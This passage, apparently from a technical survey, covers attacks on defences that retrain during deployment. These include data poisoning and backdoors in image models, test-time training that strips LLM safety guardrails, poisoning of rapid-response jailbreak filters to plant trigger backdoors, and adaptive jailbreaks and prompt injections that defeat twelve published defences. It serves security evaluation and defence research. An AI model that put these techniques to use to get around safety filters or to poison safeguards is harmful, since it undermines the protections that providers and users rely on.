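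Carlini tested the attack on CIFAR-10, SVHN house numbers, and STL-10, a dataset with 1,000 labelled and 100,000 unlabelled images. The table shows successes out of eight attempts for the three most accurate learners. Carlini did not test UDA on STL-10.

| Learner | Share of unlabelled data poisoned | CIFAR-10 | SVHN | STL-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MixMatch | 0.1% | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| MixMatch | 0.5% | 8 | 5 | 7 |
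| UDA | 0.1% | 5 | 5 | – |
| UDA | 0.5% | 8 | 6 | – |
| FixMatch | 0.1% | 7 | 7 | 6 |
| FixMatch | 0.5% | 8 | 8 | 8 |

The average success rate was 67% with 0.1% of the data poisoned (50 images in a pool of 50,000) and 91% with 0.5%. The poisoned networks were as accurate on ordinary test images as clean ones, so a standard accuracy test would not reveal the attack. AutoAttack would be unlikely to reveal it either, because the attacker needs only one image out of thousands to be misclassified.

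Four older methods (VAT, Pi Model, Mean Teacher and Pseudo Labels) resisted the attack much better but made far more mistakes on ordinary images. When Carlini trained the three newer methods to a lower accuracy, they became harder to poison too. He concludes that better methods will probably make the problem worse, because they draw more information from the unlabelled data. More labels helped some methods. With 4,000 labelled CIFAR-10 images instead of 40, the attack succeeded in one of eight attempts against MixMatch, but still in seven of eight against FixMatch.

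The main version of the attack requires the attacker to know at least one labelled training image. When the attacker knew none and poisoned 1% of the pool, every attempt still made the network misclassify the target, and about half produced the chosen label.

Robust self-training is probably less exposed to this attack. Its first classifier trains only on labelled images and assigns all the pseudo-labels at once, so a label can't spread from one unlabelled image to the next. Uesato and colleagues also tried a variant that keeps updating its targets from the network's current predictions, which looks more vulnerable. Even when pseudo-labels are assigned only once, an attacker could upload images that the first classifier is likely to mislabel. The experiments with wrong pseudo-labels are weak evidence against this risk, because they measured average accuracy and not whether an attacker could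 cause one chosen mistake.

### Why each trial takes a full training run

Carlini's attacker doesn't have to solve a bilevel problem, because blending two images takes no training. The evaluator must still train a network on the poisoned pool to find out whether the attack worked, since the wrong label appears only through training on those images. Checking the network early in training may also mislead, because the label can spread most of the way along the series of blended images and then stop.

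A single FixMatch run took 20 GPU-hours on CIFAR-10 and more than five days on STL-10. Eight CIFAR-10 attempts therefore took 160 GPU-hours, and the seven successes among them are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 47% to over 99%. Each of these training runs tested only one image, whereas one run of AutoAttack on a fixed model tests thousands.

To find out whether some images are easier to poison than others, Carlini trained another 1,600 networks, one for each pairing of 40 starting images with 40 targets. Full-length training would have taken 32,000 GPU-hours, so he shortened it and halved the unlabelled data, which reduced the attack's success rate to 51%. The results varied greatly from image to image, and he found no explanation. An evaluator who tests only a few targets could therefore overestimate or underestimate the attack's success rate.

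Combining several targets in one run would save computation, but the attacks might interfere with one another. Carlini had a related problem when he tried to find the best arrangement of poisoned images. Each image's effect depended on which others were present, so he couldn't measure the effects separately.

His most promising defence also uses the training process. After every epoch, the developer records the network's prediction for each unlabelled image. The prediction for an ordinary image depends on many other images, while the prediction for a poisoned image closely follows those for a few neighbours in the series. The developer removes images whose predictions follow their neighbours' this closely and trains again from the start, which doubles the training time.

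In Carlini's experiments, this method separated poisoned from clean images perfectly whenever the attack had worked. When the attack had failed, the method still found every poisoned image but wrongly flagged about 0.1% of the clean ones. The clean images that came closest to being flagged were near-duplicates of one another, so removing them would barely reduce accuracy.

Carlini expects future attacks to defeat this defence. Testing such an attack would be slow, because the attacker has to get past the filter in the first training run and still cause the mistake in the second. Each attempt on CIFAR-10 would take about 40 GPU-hours.

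### Retraining surrogates while crafting the poison

Other poisoning attacks need training runs to design the images as well as to test them. *Sleeper Agent* (Souri, Fowl and colleagues, 2021) plants a backdoor, a hidden weakness that the attacker can trigger later. The attacker slightly alters a small share of the training images but leaves their labels correct. After the developer trains on them, the network works normally, except that adding a small colourful patch to, say, a photograph of a dog makes the network classify it as a cat. The patch never appears in the training data.

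The attacker has to choose changes that will have this effect after training, which is a bilevel problem like the one facing an attacker of a transductive defence. Souri and colleagues avoid differentiating through the training by matching two gradients. They calculate both with respect to the parameters of a surrogate, a network that the attacker trains to stand in for the developer's. One is the gradient that the altered images produce in normal training, and the other is the gradient that would train the network to make the mistake the attacker wants. They adjust the images until the two gradients point in nearly the same direction, so that training on the images also produces the mistake.

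A surrogate trained on clean data poorly predicts how a network trained on poisoned data will behave. Souri and colleagues therefore pause the attack at regular intervals, retrain the surrogate on the current poisoned images and continue with the new parameters. FPA similarly alternates between attack and training.

On CIFAR-10, the attacker altered 1% of the training images by at most 16/255 per pixel value. The table shows how often the patch produced the attacker's target label in a newly trained network with the same architecture as the surrogates. The number of training runs is calculated by counting each retraining as a full run and excluding the final network.

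| Surrogates | Retrainings of each | Training runs to craft the images | Success rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 63.5 |
| 2 | 0 | 2 | 64.7 |
| 4 | 0 | 4 | 74.8 |
| 1 | 4 | 5 | 85.3 |
| 2 | 4 | 10 | 87.4 |
| 4 | 4 | 20 | 88.5 |

Retraining a single surrogate four times raised the attack's success rate by almost 22 points, about twice as much as training four separate surrogates once each. Increasing the training runs from five to twenty added only three points, less than the spread between experiments. On ImageNet, with 0.05% of the images altered, retraining twice raised the success rate from 22% to 44%.

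When the attacker didn't know the developer's architecture, using varied surrogate models helped more than retraining. Images crafted on one ResNet-18 with four retrainings succeeded 29% of the time against MobileNet-V2 and 32% against VGG11. Images crafted on four surrogates with other architectures, without retraining, succeeded 42% and 55% of the time. An attacker facing a transductive defence normally knows the architecture, so comparisons with a known architecture are more relevant there.

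An evaluator who skips the retraining would therefore underestimate this attack considerably. The attack's gradient matching is also only an approximation. Engstrom and colleagues' 2025 poisoning attack, which differentiates through the entire training run, suggests that more accurate gradients can do even more damage.

Souri and colleagues poisoned labelled data, but their approach could in principle work on an unlabelled pool too. The altered images still look like their true class, so the first classifier in robust self-training would probably give most of them the right pseudo-label. Testing whether the backdoor would survive adversarial training in step 3 would require repeating that step for every candidate pool.

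Few evaluators would have enough compute to retrain the most robust models on poisoned data. If the developer uses ten PGD steps per training image, each image takes eleven gradient passes, so one epoch on Carmon and colleagues' 550,000 images takes about 6 million passes. A 100-step PGD attack on all 10,000 test images takes 1 million. To test a single set of poisoned data, even one epoch on 300 million generated images would take 3.3 billion passes, 3,300 times as many as that attack.

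## Language models that keep training after deployment

Deployed language models can also change in response to the inputs they receive. In test-time training, the provider updates the model's parameters on the text a user sends, just before the model answers. In rapid response, the provider leaves the model unchanged and retrains a separate filter on variants of attacks that have already succeeded.

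Most of the attacks are jailbreaks, prompts written to get harmful answers from a model trained to refuse. The attacker can usually write anything, so there is no perturbation budget. Researchers report the attack success rate instead of robust accuracy. A better attack can only raise this rate, so a measured value is a lower bound.

### Training on the user's prompt

Developers use test-time training to make models better at hard tasks, not to defend them. The model takes a few gradient steps on the prompt or on related examples, answers with the new parameters and then returns to the old ones. An attacker facing a transductive image defence controls only unlabelled inputs, but a user of test-time training may also supply the answers that the model trains on.

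Antonelli, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2026), in *Test-Time Training Undermines Safety Guardrails*, tested three threat models:

- **Self-supervised:** the model trains to predict the words of the prompt, and the attacker controls nothing else.
- **Few-shot:** the model trains on a handful of examples from the user, and the attacker supplies harmful ones.
- **Generation-phase:** the attacker influences which answer to the prompt the model trains towards.

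They sampled ten answers to each of 50 harmful requests. The table shows the percentage of requests that got at least one harmful answer. All figures are for LoRA, which trains a small set of added parameters and leaves the original ones unchanged.

| Model | No training | Self-supervised | Few-shot | Generation-phase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 8 | 26 | 100 | 92 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 2 | 38 | 100 | 96 |
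| Gemma 7B | 10 | 8 | 96 | 90 |
| Llama3 8B | 2 | 22 | 98 | 88 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0 | 16 | 100 | 100 |
| Qwen3 32B | 2 | 2 | 78 | 96 |
| Llama3 70B | 4 | 8 | 94 | 92 |
| Average | 4 | 17 | 95 | 93 |

Each figure is the best result from four training lengths (1, 2, 5 and 10 steps), which makes the self-supervised attack look stronger. With the same number of steps for every model, its average is between 6% and 13%. The few-shot result hardly depends on this choice, since its average at five steps is also 95%. With the same harmful examples in the conversation but no training on them, the average was 11%, so the damage comes from the change in parameters.

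Antonelli and colleagues also attacked GPT-OSS 120B through Tinker, a commercial fine-tuning service, for less than two dollars. After ten steps, the few-shot attack succeeded on every request and the generation-phase attack on 98%. The self-supervised attack never succeeded there.

Short training can also break a model so that it only repeats itself or produces gibberish. The language model that judged the answers classified all 50 examples of such output as harmful. Antonelli and colleagues therefore added a second check and counted broken answers as safe.

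They propose that the provider compare the model before and after each update on a private set of harmful texts, and reject the update if it makes those texts much more likely. On four models, this check caught every few-shot attack and rejected at most 2% of harmless updates. They didn't test it against an attacker who tries to evade it, and they expect that such an attacker could succeed by guessing the private texts or training against similar public ones.

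*Test-Time Immunization* (2025) uses training during deployment as a defence. A detector checks incoming prompts for jailbreaks, and the model trains on those the detector flags. Earlier inputs therefore affect later answers, as with RMC. An evaluator would have to consider attackers who evade the detector, so that no training happens, and attackers who trigger it on purpose to steer the training.

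### The search over prompts that remains to be done

Antonelli and colleagues write all three attacks as one bilevel problem, with the same structure as the attack on a transductive defence:

max over x̃ and ψ of log p_θ′(y | x̃), where θ′ = Γ(θ, x̃, ψ)

Here x̃ is the prompt, ψ is any other training text the attacker supplies, y is a harmful answer, and θ′ are the parameters after the update. A full attack would search for the prompt and the training text together and re-run the update for each candidate pair.

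Most of the experiments use the plain harmful request as the prompt and text from an existing dataset for training, with no search over either. The exception is an experiment on Llama3 8B that combined few-shot training with known jailbreak prompts. The strongest of these prompts succeeded on 68% of requests without training, 72% after one training step and nearly 100% after five. Antonelli and colleagues call this a first step and leave the full search to future work.

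A full search could add little to the few-shot attack, which already succeeds almost every time. It could change the self-supervised figures much more. The self-supervised setting is the only one where the attacker has to work through the prompt alone, and nobody has yet optimised the prompt for the training it causes. The 2% figure for Qwen3 32B is therefore weak evidence that large models are safe to train on their users' prompts.

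The search would take more computation than a normal jailbreak search, but not impossibly more. GCG, a well-known gradient-based attack, tries 512 candidate prompts in each of 500 steps, or 256,000 in total. Testing a candidate on a fixed model takes one forward pass. If a training step takes as much computation as three forward passes, one training step per candidate multiplies the search's computation by about four, and five multiply it by 16. Each candidate also produces different model parameters, so the attacker can't simply run all 512 through the same model in one batch.

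### Retraining a filter on observed attacks

Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024), in *Rapid Response*, start from the assumption that some jailbreaks will always succeed. They suggest that providers watch for successful attacks and quickly block others of the same kind. Their best method works as follows:

1. A filter, itself a language model, checks each prompt before the main model sees it.
2. The provider reviews answers afterwards and finds a jailbreak that got through.
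3. Another language model writes up to 1,000 variants of that jailbreak, aimed at different harmful requests. Peng and colleagues call this proliferation.
4. The provider fine-tunes the filter on these variants and on harmless prompts.

They also tried four alternatives to fine-tuning, such as having a language model write text patterns to block. Fine-tuning gave the best protection and caused the smallest increase in refusals of harmless prompts. After the filter had seen one example of each attack strategy, the success rate fell more than 240-fold on new attacks of the same kind and more than 15-fold on modified versions. Training on the variants accounts for much of this drop. Across both kinds of attack, the success rate was 12% when the filter trained only on the observed examples and about 1.3% with the full set of variants.

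The attacks came from six published jailbreak strategies that need no access to the model's parameters. Some use another model to rewrite a prompt repeatedly, some spread the request over several turns, and some encode it. Peng and colleagues chose the modified versions of the attacks in advance. For one strategy, they trained the filter on requests in a Caesar cipher or ASCII codes, then tested it on requests in Morse code. No attacker revised a prompt in response to the retrained filter. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that attackers who know about rapid response might find ways to exploit it, and call for further research.

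A transductive defence such as RMC updates its network on an image before classifying it, whereas rapid response updates its filter only after an attack has succeeded. The filter is fixed between updates, so an evaluator can attack the current version directly. Simulating the retraining matters when an attacker wants a jailbreak to keep working after the next update or wants to influence what the filter learns.

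The method also lets each new kind of attack succeed at least once. Peng and colleagues note that the method may not be enough where a single harmful answer can do serious damage.

### How fixed defences fare against stronger attacks

The protection between updates depends on how well a fixed filter resists a determined attacker. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested twelve defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections, which are instructions hidden in material that a model reads for its user, such as an e-mail. Most of the papers introducing these defences had reported attack success rates near zero. Nasr and colleagues used gradient-based attacks, reinforcement learning, an evolutionary search in which a language model proposed changes, and a competition with more than 500 human participants.

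| Type of defence | Defence | Success of the adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|
| Extra instructions in the prompt | Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching | above 95% |
| Extra instructions in the prompt | RPO | 98% |
| Training on known attacks | Circuit Breakers | 100% |
| Training on known attacks | StruQ | all cases tested |
| Training on known attacks | MetaSecAlign | 96% |
| Separate filter | Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | above 90% |
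| Separate filter | PIGuard | 71% |
| Hidden test the attacker doesn't know | MELON | 95% |
| Hidden test the attacker doesn't know | Data Sentinel | over 80% accuracy on the attacker's task |

The benchmarks differ, so the rows can't be used to rank the defences. Nasr and colleagues also report success rates for a fixed list of known attacks, as low as 1% against Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching and 2% against MetaSecAlign. The attack on MELON succeeded 76% of the time even when the attacker didn't know how the defence works.

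None of the twelve defences is described as retraining in response to the attacker. Developers trained several, including at least three of the four filters, on known attacks before deployment. Model Armor is a proprietary Google product, so outsiders can't tell whether Google updated it during the tests. The other eleven stayed the same throughout, and their original evaluations failed because the attacks were weak, not because they targeted an outdated model.

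Given these results, a patient attacker can probably get past any one version of a rapid-response filter. The results don't show how long the attacker would need, or whether the provider would notice before the attack succeeded. *Self-Evolving Defense* (2026) reports that adaptive jailbreaks also defeated two other defences, and argues that a defence should keep learning because attackers keep learning too.

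Automated search is also less dependable for text than PGD is for images. On a selected set of scenarios, the search attack succeeded 69% of the time, while the human participants together succeeded every time. Evaluating a continually updated safeguard would therefore require both a program that simulates the retraining and people who keep attacking as the updates arrive.

### Attackers who supply the training examples

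Rapid response learns from jailbreaks that attackers have written. *Rapid Poison* (Huang, Chang and colleagues, 2026) studies an attacker who exploits this. According to the paper, Anthropic uses rapid response in the safeguards for some of its models. The attacker can submit jailbreaks but can't alter the harmless training prompts or any labels. Each submission must be a genuine jailbreak, or the provider would not collect it.

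In these jailbreaks, the attacker hides instructions for the model that writes the variants. Because that model writes several variants of each example, 18 submissions were enough to poison 1% of a training set of 6,000 examples. Huang and colleagues used this attack for two purposes.

The first was to make the filter block harmless prompts of a particular kind. The filter then blocked up to 100% of harmless prompts in a chosen format and 98% of harmless questions about professional law. Across five chosen subjects, it blocked 78% on average, compared with about 5% for other subjects. A provider that monitored only the overall refusal rate might miss this.

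The second was to plant a backdoor, so that the filter would pass harmful requests containing a trigger the attacker had chosen. The filter missed up to 96% of these requests. The backdoor also worked, though less reliably, for some of the jailbreak strategies the filter had just trained on.

A provider can make the pipeline harder to poison. When Huang and colleagues used Meta SecAlign, a model trained to ignore hidden instructions, to write the variants, the share of law questions wrongly blocked fell from 98% to 0%. But the hidden instructions were fixed and written by hand, and Nasr and colleagues had raised the success rate against Meta SecAlign from 2% to 96% by adapting their attack. Huang and colleagues therefore describe their own attack as a lower bound. A separate screening model missed about 10% of the poisoned submissions, so an attacker might get past it by submitting more.

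Unlike Peng and colleagues, Huang and colleagues let the attacker shape the examples. But their attacker did not simulate the retraining to search for better poison, which an attacker using FPA or GMSA would do. No one appears to have published an attack of that kind on rapid response yet.

### Safeguards that companies update continually

*Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a filter that the security company Sangfor has been updating in this way since April 2026. When staff confirm a new threat, language models generate and check about 4,000 training examples. The system then trains a new filter from the same base model on all the data kept so far. Over two months, the system handled 14 of 15 new threats without further help from staff.

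The paper follows six of these updates. The filter reached an F1 score of at least 95 on each new threat (F1 combines missed attacks and false alarms, and 100 is the best score). The final version scored between 92 and 97 on attacks the researchers reproduced from three published methods. These tests used held-out customer traffic and existing attacks, not an attacker who responds to the updates.

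Ming and colleagues keep a person in the loop partly because this should make the system "hard to poison", but they report no test of that claim. Confirming that an example is a real attack may not be enough, since the poisoned submissions in *Rapid Poison* were real attacks. Training each version from the base model lets Sangfor discard a bad one, but if poisoned data went unnoticed, every later version would train on it again.

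*AdaptiveGuard* (2025) updates its filter on prompts that look unusual. In its test of continual learning, the researchers trained one filter on ten attacks in sequence and scored it after each update on the attack it had just learned. When Ming and colleagues tried AdaptiveGuard on two kinds of misinformation written in ordinary language, the detector never flagged it as unusual, so the filter never updated. An attacker who knows the rule could keep prompts ordinary enough to prevent an update.

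*GuardrailAgent* (2026) updates stored knowledge about jailbreaks instead of retraining a model. It searches for new public datasets, uses their popularity as a rough sign of quality, and adds material without human review. An attacker might therefore publish a misleading dataset and make it look popular, much as Carlini's attacker could post images where a developer would collect them.

### Re-running the training at this scale

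Neither test-time training nor rapid response requires an evaluator to repeat the large model's original training. Test-time training took at most ten steps in these experiments, and rapid response retrains only the filter. Sangfor's filter has 1.7 billion parameters and takes about six hours to fine-tune on eight H100 GPUs, or about 48 GPU-hours. Ten rounds of an attack like GMSA would take about 480 GPU-hours for fine-tuning alone.

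The evaluator would also have to generate and check the examples again, because poisoned submissions affect the filter through that step. This adds about eight hours per round, so ten rounds would take 140 hours, or nearly six days. If fine-tuning compute grows in proportion to model size, a filter with 12 billion parameters, the size that Huang and colleagues attacked, would need about 3,400 GPU-hours on the same data. An AI company could afford this, but few academic groups could do it often. The generated examples also differ between runs, so the attacker faces private randomness even before fine-tuning begins.

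A smaller stand-in model would need less compute, but the available results give mixed support for using one. Antonelli and colleagues adapted the training settings for their two largest models from smaller ones. After two steps of few-shot training, the attack succeeded on 100% of requests with Qwen3 8B but 8% with Qwen3 32B. For Llama3, the figures were 96% with the 8B model and 28% with the 70B model. After five steps, the attack succeeded on at least 78% of requests with each of the four models. An evaluator could have correctly predicted from the small models that the large ones would fail, but not how much training it would take.

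Even the same model can give different results under different settings. After ten steps of few-shot training on Qwen3 8B, the attack succeeded on every request when the researchers trained the model on their own machines, but on only 2% when they trained it through Tinker with a learning rate four times as high.

Huang and colleagues planted their backdoor in filters with 86 million and 12 billion parameters, so the weakness isn't limited to one size. Ming and colleagues report that their update method also works with base models of two to eight billion parameters. But neither group optimised an attack against the retraining of a small filter and then measured how well it worked on a large one, the test that would justify using the small filter as a stand-in.

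## What evaluators do when full retraining is too expensive

To save computation, evaluators substitute a small filter for a large one, test fewer images, shrink the batches, re-run the training fewer times or stop it early. Some of these shortcuts make a defence look more robust than a full evaluation would, and others less.

### How each shortcut changes the result

The table gives the likely error in measured robust accuracy, compared with a full evaluation. A seed is the number that determines a program's random choices.

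| Shortcut | Likely error |
|---|---|
| Fewer test images, drawn at random | No bias, but more noise |
| Smaller batches | Usually too low, if the defender learns from the batch |
| Fewer retraining rounds in the attack | Too high |
| Shorter training in the attacker's simulation | Too high |
| Shorter training in the final test | Usually too low |
| Smaller model in the attacker's simulation | Too high |
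| Smaller model throughout | Unclear, because it is a different defence |
| One seed in the attack, new seeds in the final test | Too high |
| The same seed in the attack and the final test | Too low |

A weaker attack raises the robustness score and a weaker defence lowers it, so an evaluator who takes shortcuts on both can't tell whether the score is too high or too low. Evaluators should take shortcuts only inside the attack and run the full defence in the final test, so that the score is still an upper bound on robustness.

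Croce and colleagues attacked a 5-step copy of HD, a defence that changes each image in 20 gradient steps. Their attack took 250 steps per image and averaged each step over four random starts. This requires about 6,000 gradient passes per image against the copy, compared with about 21,000 against the full version.

The evaluators ran contrastive reversal with batches of 50 images instead of 512, which could have weakened the defence because it compares each image with others in its batch. Judging by the transfer attacks, the smaller batches apparently made little difference. Accuracy on transferred AutoAttack images was 67.0% with the small batches and 67.8% in the original paper, and accuracy on the strongest transferred images was 63.9% and 63.8% respectively.

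The attacker in this test might have had an unfair advantage because it controlled the whole batch, including the comparison images. Croce and colleagues therefore built a version with separate comparison images that the attacker couldn't see. In that version, the defence did no better than its base model, even against transferred images.

With a known seed and no averaging, accuracy for the same defence fell from 58.4% to 56.4%. This figure understates robustness, since a real attacker wouldn't know the seed. Crafting an attack against one seed and testing it on another can overstate robustness, by a far larger margin. In the DANN example, the same batch left 11% accuracy in the attacker's simulation and 79% in the defender's run.

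Running fewer rounds weakens the evaluation of some defences more than others. Chen and colleagues used three rounds against DENT instead of their usual ten, which probably made little difference because the later rounds hardly improved the attack. Using only three rounds against DANN would probably have made it look more robust, because GMSA-MIN's batches kept getting stronger.

### Sampling error

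Chen and colleagues tested both RMC and DENT on 1,000 images to save computation. If a defence classifies a share p of all attacked images correctly, a random sample of n images gives a 95% margin of error of about

±1.96 · √( p(1 − p)/n )

At 50% robust accuracy, the 95% margin of error is 9.8 percentage points with 100 images, 3.1 with 1,000 and 1.0 with 10,000. DENT's largest gain over a base model was 2.4 points, which is within the margin for 1,000 images.

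Comparing two models makes the margin wider if the evaluator draws a separate sample for each. With 1,000 images per model, the margin for the difference is about 4.4 points. Testing both models on the same images is more precise, because an image that is easy or hard for both no longer affects the comparison. Only the images on which they disagree matter. If b images fool only the base model and c images fool only the defended one, the gain is (b − c)/n, with a margin of about

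±1.96 · √(b + c) / n

One of DENT's base models classified 580 of 1,000 attacked images correctly on its own and 593 with DENT. If DENT corrected 13 images and introduced no new errors, the gain is 1.3 ± 0.7 percentage points. If it corrected 53 and introduced 40 new errors, the gain is the same but the margin of error is 1.9 points, so the gain could be due to chance. Both cases fit the published totals, so evaluators should also publish the numbers of corrections and new errors, which takes no extra computation.

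A narrow margin doesn't correct a biased comparison. DENT faced weaker attacks than its base models, and testing more images wouldn't change that.

Retraining adds a source of error that the usual margin-of-error formula omits. All the images in a batch are tested on the same trained model, so an unlucky training run affects every result. Suppose robust accuracy varies between runs with a standard deviation of two points. One run with 1,000 images then has a margin of error of about 5.0 points at 50% accuracy. Testing 10,000 images on that run reduces the margin only to 4.0 points, while five runs with 1,000 new images each reduce it to 2.2. An evaluator with more computation available should therefore add training runs before testing more images.

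An evaluator who tests an image on several retrained models should average the results, rather than count the image as a success for the attacker if it fools any one of them. If 80% of retrained models classify an image correctly, the chance that five of them all do so is only 33%.

### What an evaluation should report

Croce and colleagues recommend six steps for defences that optimise at test time, as an addition to the general guidelines by Carlini and colleagues:

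1. Attack the underlying fixed model, and perhaps other models too, and transfer the images to the defence. Include altered images that failed to fool the original target.
2. Use attacks without gradients, such as Square Attack and RayS, to check that the defence is more robust than the fixed model.
3. Where possible, attack the full defence with APGD, using several losses and restarts.
4. If the gradients fail, use BPDA and try different approximations.
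5. Average over the defence's randomness with EoT, or fix the seed at each attack step.
6. Design an attack for the particular defence and check that it does more damage than attacks that ignore how the defence works.

Each step can fail if the evaluator is careless. The designers' own evaluation of the anti-adversary defence included attacks that use only the predicted label, and accuracy was 86.0% both with and without the defence, suspiciously close to the 88.0% on clean images. Croce and colleagues suspected a misused attack or too few iterations, and the RayS attack with 10,000 queries per image reduced both figures to 66.6%.

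Trying other models in step 1 matters when the base model has misleading gradients. For ATLD+, images crafted on the defence's own base model did less damage than images crafted on another adversarially trained network, which suggested that the base model's gradients were misleading. A direct attack with 100 restarts on the full defence reduced its accuracy to 12.6%.

For a defence that retrains, the evaluator should also report how many complete training runs the attack and the final test each used, and how much computation each took. Without these figures, a reader can't tell whether "adaptive attack" means one simulated update or a hundred. The final test should use new seeds that the attacker had not seen when selecting the best batch.

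A single score also does not show whether a larger attack would have lowered it further. AID-purifier on SVHN, the house-number dataset, kept 62.0% accuracy against transferred images at a perturbation budget of 12/255. A direct attack reduced this to 29.1%, and a longer one with 1,000 steps and ten restarts reduced it to 25.0%. Plotting robust accuracy against attack compute, for example after 1, 3, 10 and 30 training runs, would be more informative.

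If the curve is still falling at the end, the last value is too high. A flat curve is harder to interpret, because the attack may be stuck. For example, FPA stalled at 54% against DANN on CIFAR-10, although GMSA broke the same defence. The evaluator therefore needs evidence that the attack can find adversarial examples when they exist.

### Testing the attack on a weakened defence

Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022), in *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, propose testing an attack on a copy of the defence that is certain to have adversarial examples. For an ordinary classifier, the test works like this:

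1. Draw random altered versions of a photograph, some well inside the perturbation budget and some at its edge.
2. Run them through the network, leaving out its last layer, to get their features.
3. Train a new last layer to put the photograph and the inner versions in one class and the edge versions in another. Skip the photograph if the layer can't separate them perfectly.
4. Run the original attack on the new classifier.

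Every edge version is now an adversarial example for the photograph. If the attack finds none, it is too weak for us to trust its result on the real defence. Zimmermann and colleagues require the attack to succeed on 95% of the photographs. They also try about as many random changes as the attack makes queries, to check that the test isn't so easy that random guessing can pass it.

They applied the test to 13 published defences, all of which stronger attacks can break. The original evaluations of 11 of them failed. In one case, the attack found an adversarial example for only 4% of the photographs. The defence's designers had forgotten to freeze the batch normalisation statistics, so the network changed during the attack. With the statistics frozen and 75 PGD steps instead of 20, the attack found one for every photograph, and the real defence's accuracy fell from 60.15% to 1% or less.

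Defences that reject suspicious inputs need two tests. In the regular test, the planted adversarial examples get past the detector. An attack that ignores the detector could pass this test if the detector rarely rejects anything, so in an inverted test the attack must find examples that the detector does reject. One published attack scored 26% and 63% on these tests because it targeted only the classifier. An attack that targeted both the classifier and the detector scored 99% and reduced the defence's accuracy from 99% to below 12%.

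An evaluation can pass the test and still be flawed, as two were. One used the classifier's predicted labels instead of the true ones, so the attack sometimes corrected a mistake. The test can't detect this error because its classifier always labels the original photograph correctly. For the other evaluation's defence, random changes succeeded more than 75% of the time, so the test was too easy.

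The test can also be too hard, and four of the improved attacks failed it even though they broke the real defences. Zimmermann and colleagues therefore advise starting with the hardest setting and making it easier until the attack succeeds nearly every time. If random guessing then does almost as well, the attack has failed the test.

This procedure doesn't carry over directly to retraining, because a defender who trains a new network would discard the planted last layer. The evaluator needs a weakness that reappears in every training run. The evaluator could add a backdoor to the copy's labelled training data, with a trigger small enough to fit within the perturbation budget. The attacker should find the trigger, or something equally effective, without being told about it.

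An easy backdoor might also show up on the base model, and a transfer attack would then pass. DANN would be a useful second test because an attacker has to target several retrained networks to break it. An evaluator whose attack leaves DANN above 50% on CIFAR-10 should hesitate to claim that a new defence is robust at the same level.

### Whether a costly attack counts as security

Real attackers have budgets and deadlines, although Athalye and colleagues reject any artificial cap on the attacker's computation. Someone who wants to get one spam message past a filter won't pay for ten training runs. Croce and colleagues suggest that slowness could even be an advantage for a defence, if the defender's extra computation forces the attacker to add even more.

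A deadline may hinder an attacker more than a limited budget does. The rounds in GMSA have to run one after another, so if training takes six hours, ten rounds take at least 60 hours however many machines the attacker has. An attacker who gets the clean images only an hour before having to submit the altered ones couldn't finish. But a deadline protects only defences whose training really depends on the batch. Against TADV, for example, the attacker can train the networks beforehand.

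The budget argument is weaker because the defender has to retrain too. By the earlier estimates, a full GMSA-AVG attack takes about 12 times as much computation as the defender needs for one batch with TADV, 21 times with DANN and up to 33 times with TLDR. Against a fixed model, 100 steps of PGD take about 300 times as much computation as a single prediction. Retraining greatly increases the attacker's computation, but it increases the defender's by an even larger factor.

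The defender must use compute on every batch, while the attacker uses it only on the batches worth attacking. Online purification comes closer to what Croce and colleagues hope for, since the successful attack on it ran the purification 1,000 times for each image, but a research group still had enough compute to run that attack.

Any protection that comes from the cost of an attack also shrinks over time. If the price of computation halves every two to three years, an attack made ten times more expensive returns to its original cost after roughly seven to ten years. A better attack method can remove the protection immediately. A cost claim is still useful if the developer states it separately, for example as "54% robust accuracy against ten training runs", so that readers can judge whether likely attackers could afford more runs.

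### How privacy auditors went from hundreds of training runs to one

Privacy researchers have a similar problem, because they need to know how one person's data affect a trained model. In membership inference, an attacker tries to tell whether a record was in the training data. Two well-known attacks, LiRA and RMIA, rely on shadow models, as *Detectability without Interference* (2026) notes. The attacker trains these models to learn how a record's presence changes the result. Tests of unlearning, which is supposed to remove a record's influence from a finished model, compare that model with ones retrained without the record.

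Differential privacy sets a limit on this influence. A training algorithm M satisfies it if, for any two datasets x and x′ that differ in one person's data and any set S of possible results,

P[M(x) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · P[M(x′) ∈ S] + δ

Here ε measures the loss of privacy, not the perturbation budget, and δ is a small allowance for exceptions. A proof gives an upper bound on ε, while an audit gives a lower bound, because a better attack could reveal a larger leak. If the lower bound is above the upper bound, the proof or the code contains an error.

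In the traditional audit, the auditor repeatedly trains models on two datasets that differ in one record, then tries to tell which models were trained with that record. If an attack detects the record with true positive rate TPR and false positive rate FPR, ε is at least ln(TPR/FPR), ignoring δ. Suppose an auditor trains 100 models with the record and 100 without it, and identifies all 200 correctly. The 95% lower limit on the TPR is about 97% and the 95% upper limit on the FPR is about 3%, so even this perfect result shows only that ε is at least about 3.5.

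Steinke, Nasr and Jagielski (2023), in *Privacy Auditing with One (1) Training Run*, replace the repeated runs with many records in one run:

1. Choose a set of test records, called canaries, and flip a coin for each to decide whether to include it in the training data.
2. Train the model once.
3. Score each canary, for instance by how much training reduced the model's loss on it.
4. Guess that the highest-scoring canaries were included and the lowest-scoring ones were not, and make no guess about the rest.

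If we ignore δ, a private algorithm limits the chance of a correct guess to e^ε/(e^ε + 1), which is 73% for ε = 1 and 98% for ε = 4. The more guesses are correct, the higher ε must be. A hundred correct guesses out of a hundred again show that ε is at least about 3.5, but with one training run instead of 200. Proving that this is valid was difficult because all the guesses depend on the same model.

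The method lost some precision in practice. For a CIFAR-10 network with a proven ε of at most 4, Steinke and colleagues measured a lower bound of 1.8, even though the auditor could see every intermediate version of the model. The true value could be anywhere between 1.8 and 4. The canaries reduced the model's accuracy by less than five percentage points.

Keinan, Shenfeld and Ligett (2025), in *How Well Can Differential Privacy Be Audited in One Run?*, explain why a better guesser can't always close such a gap. They describe three algorithms that provide no differential privacy at all but look nearly private in a one-run audit:

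- An algorithm publishes one randomly chosen record. That person has no privacy, but the auditor learns nothing about the many others and needs many guesses for a reliable result.
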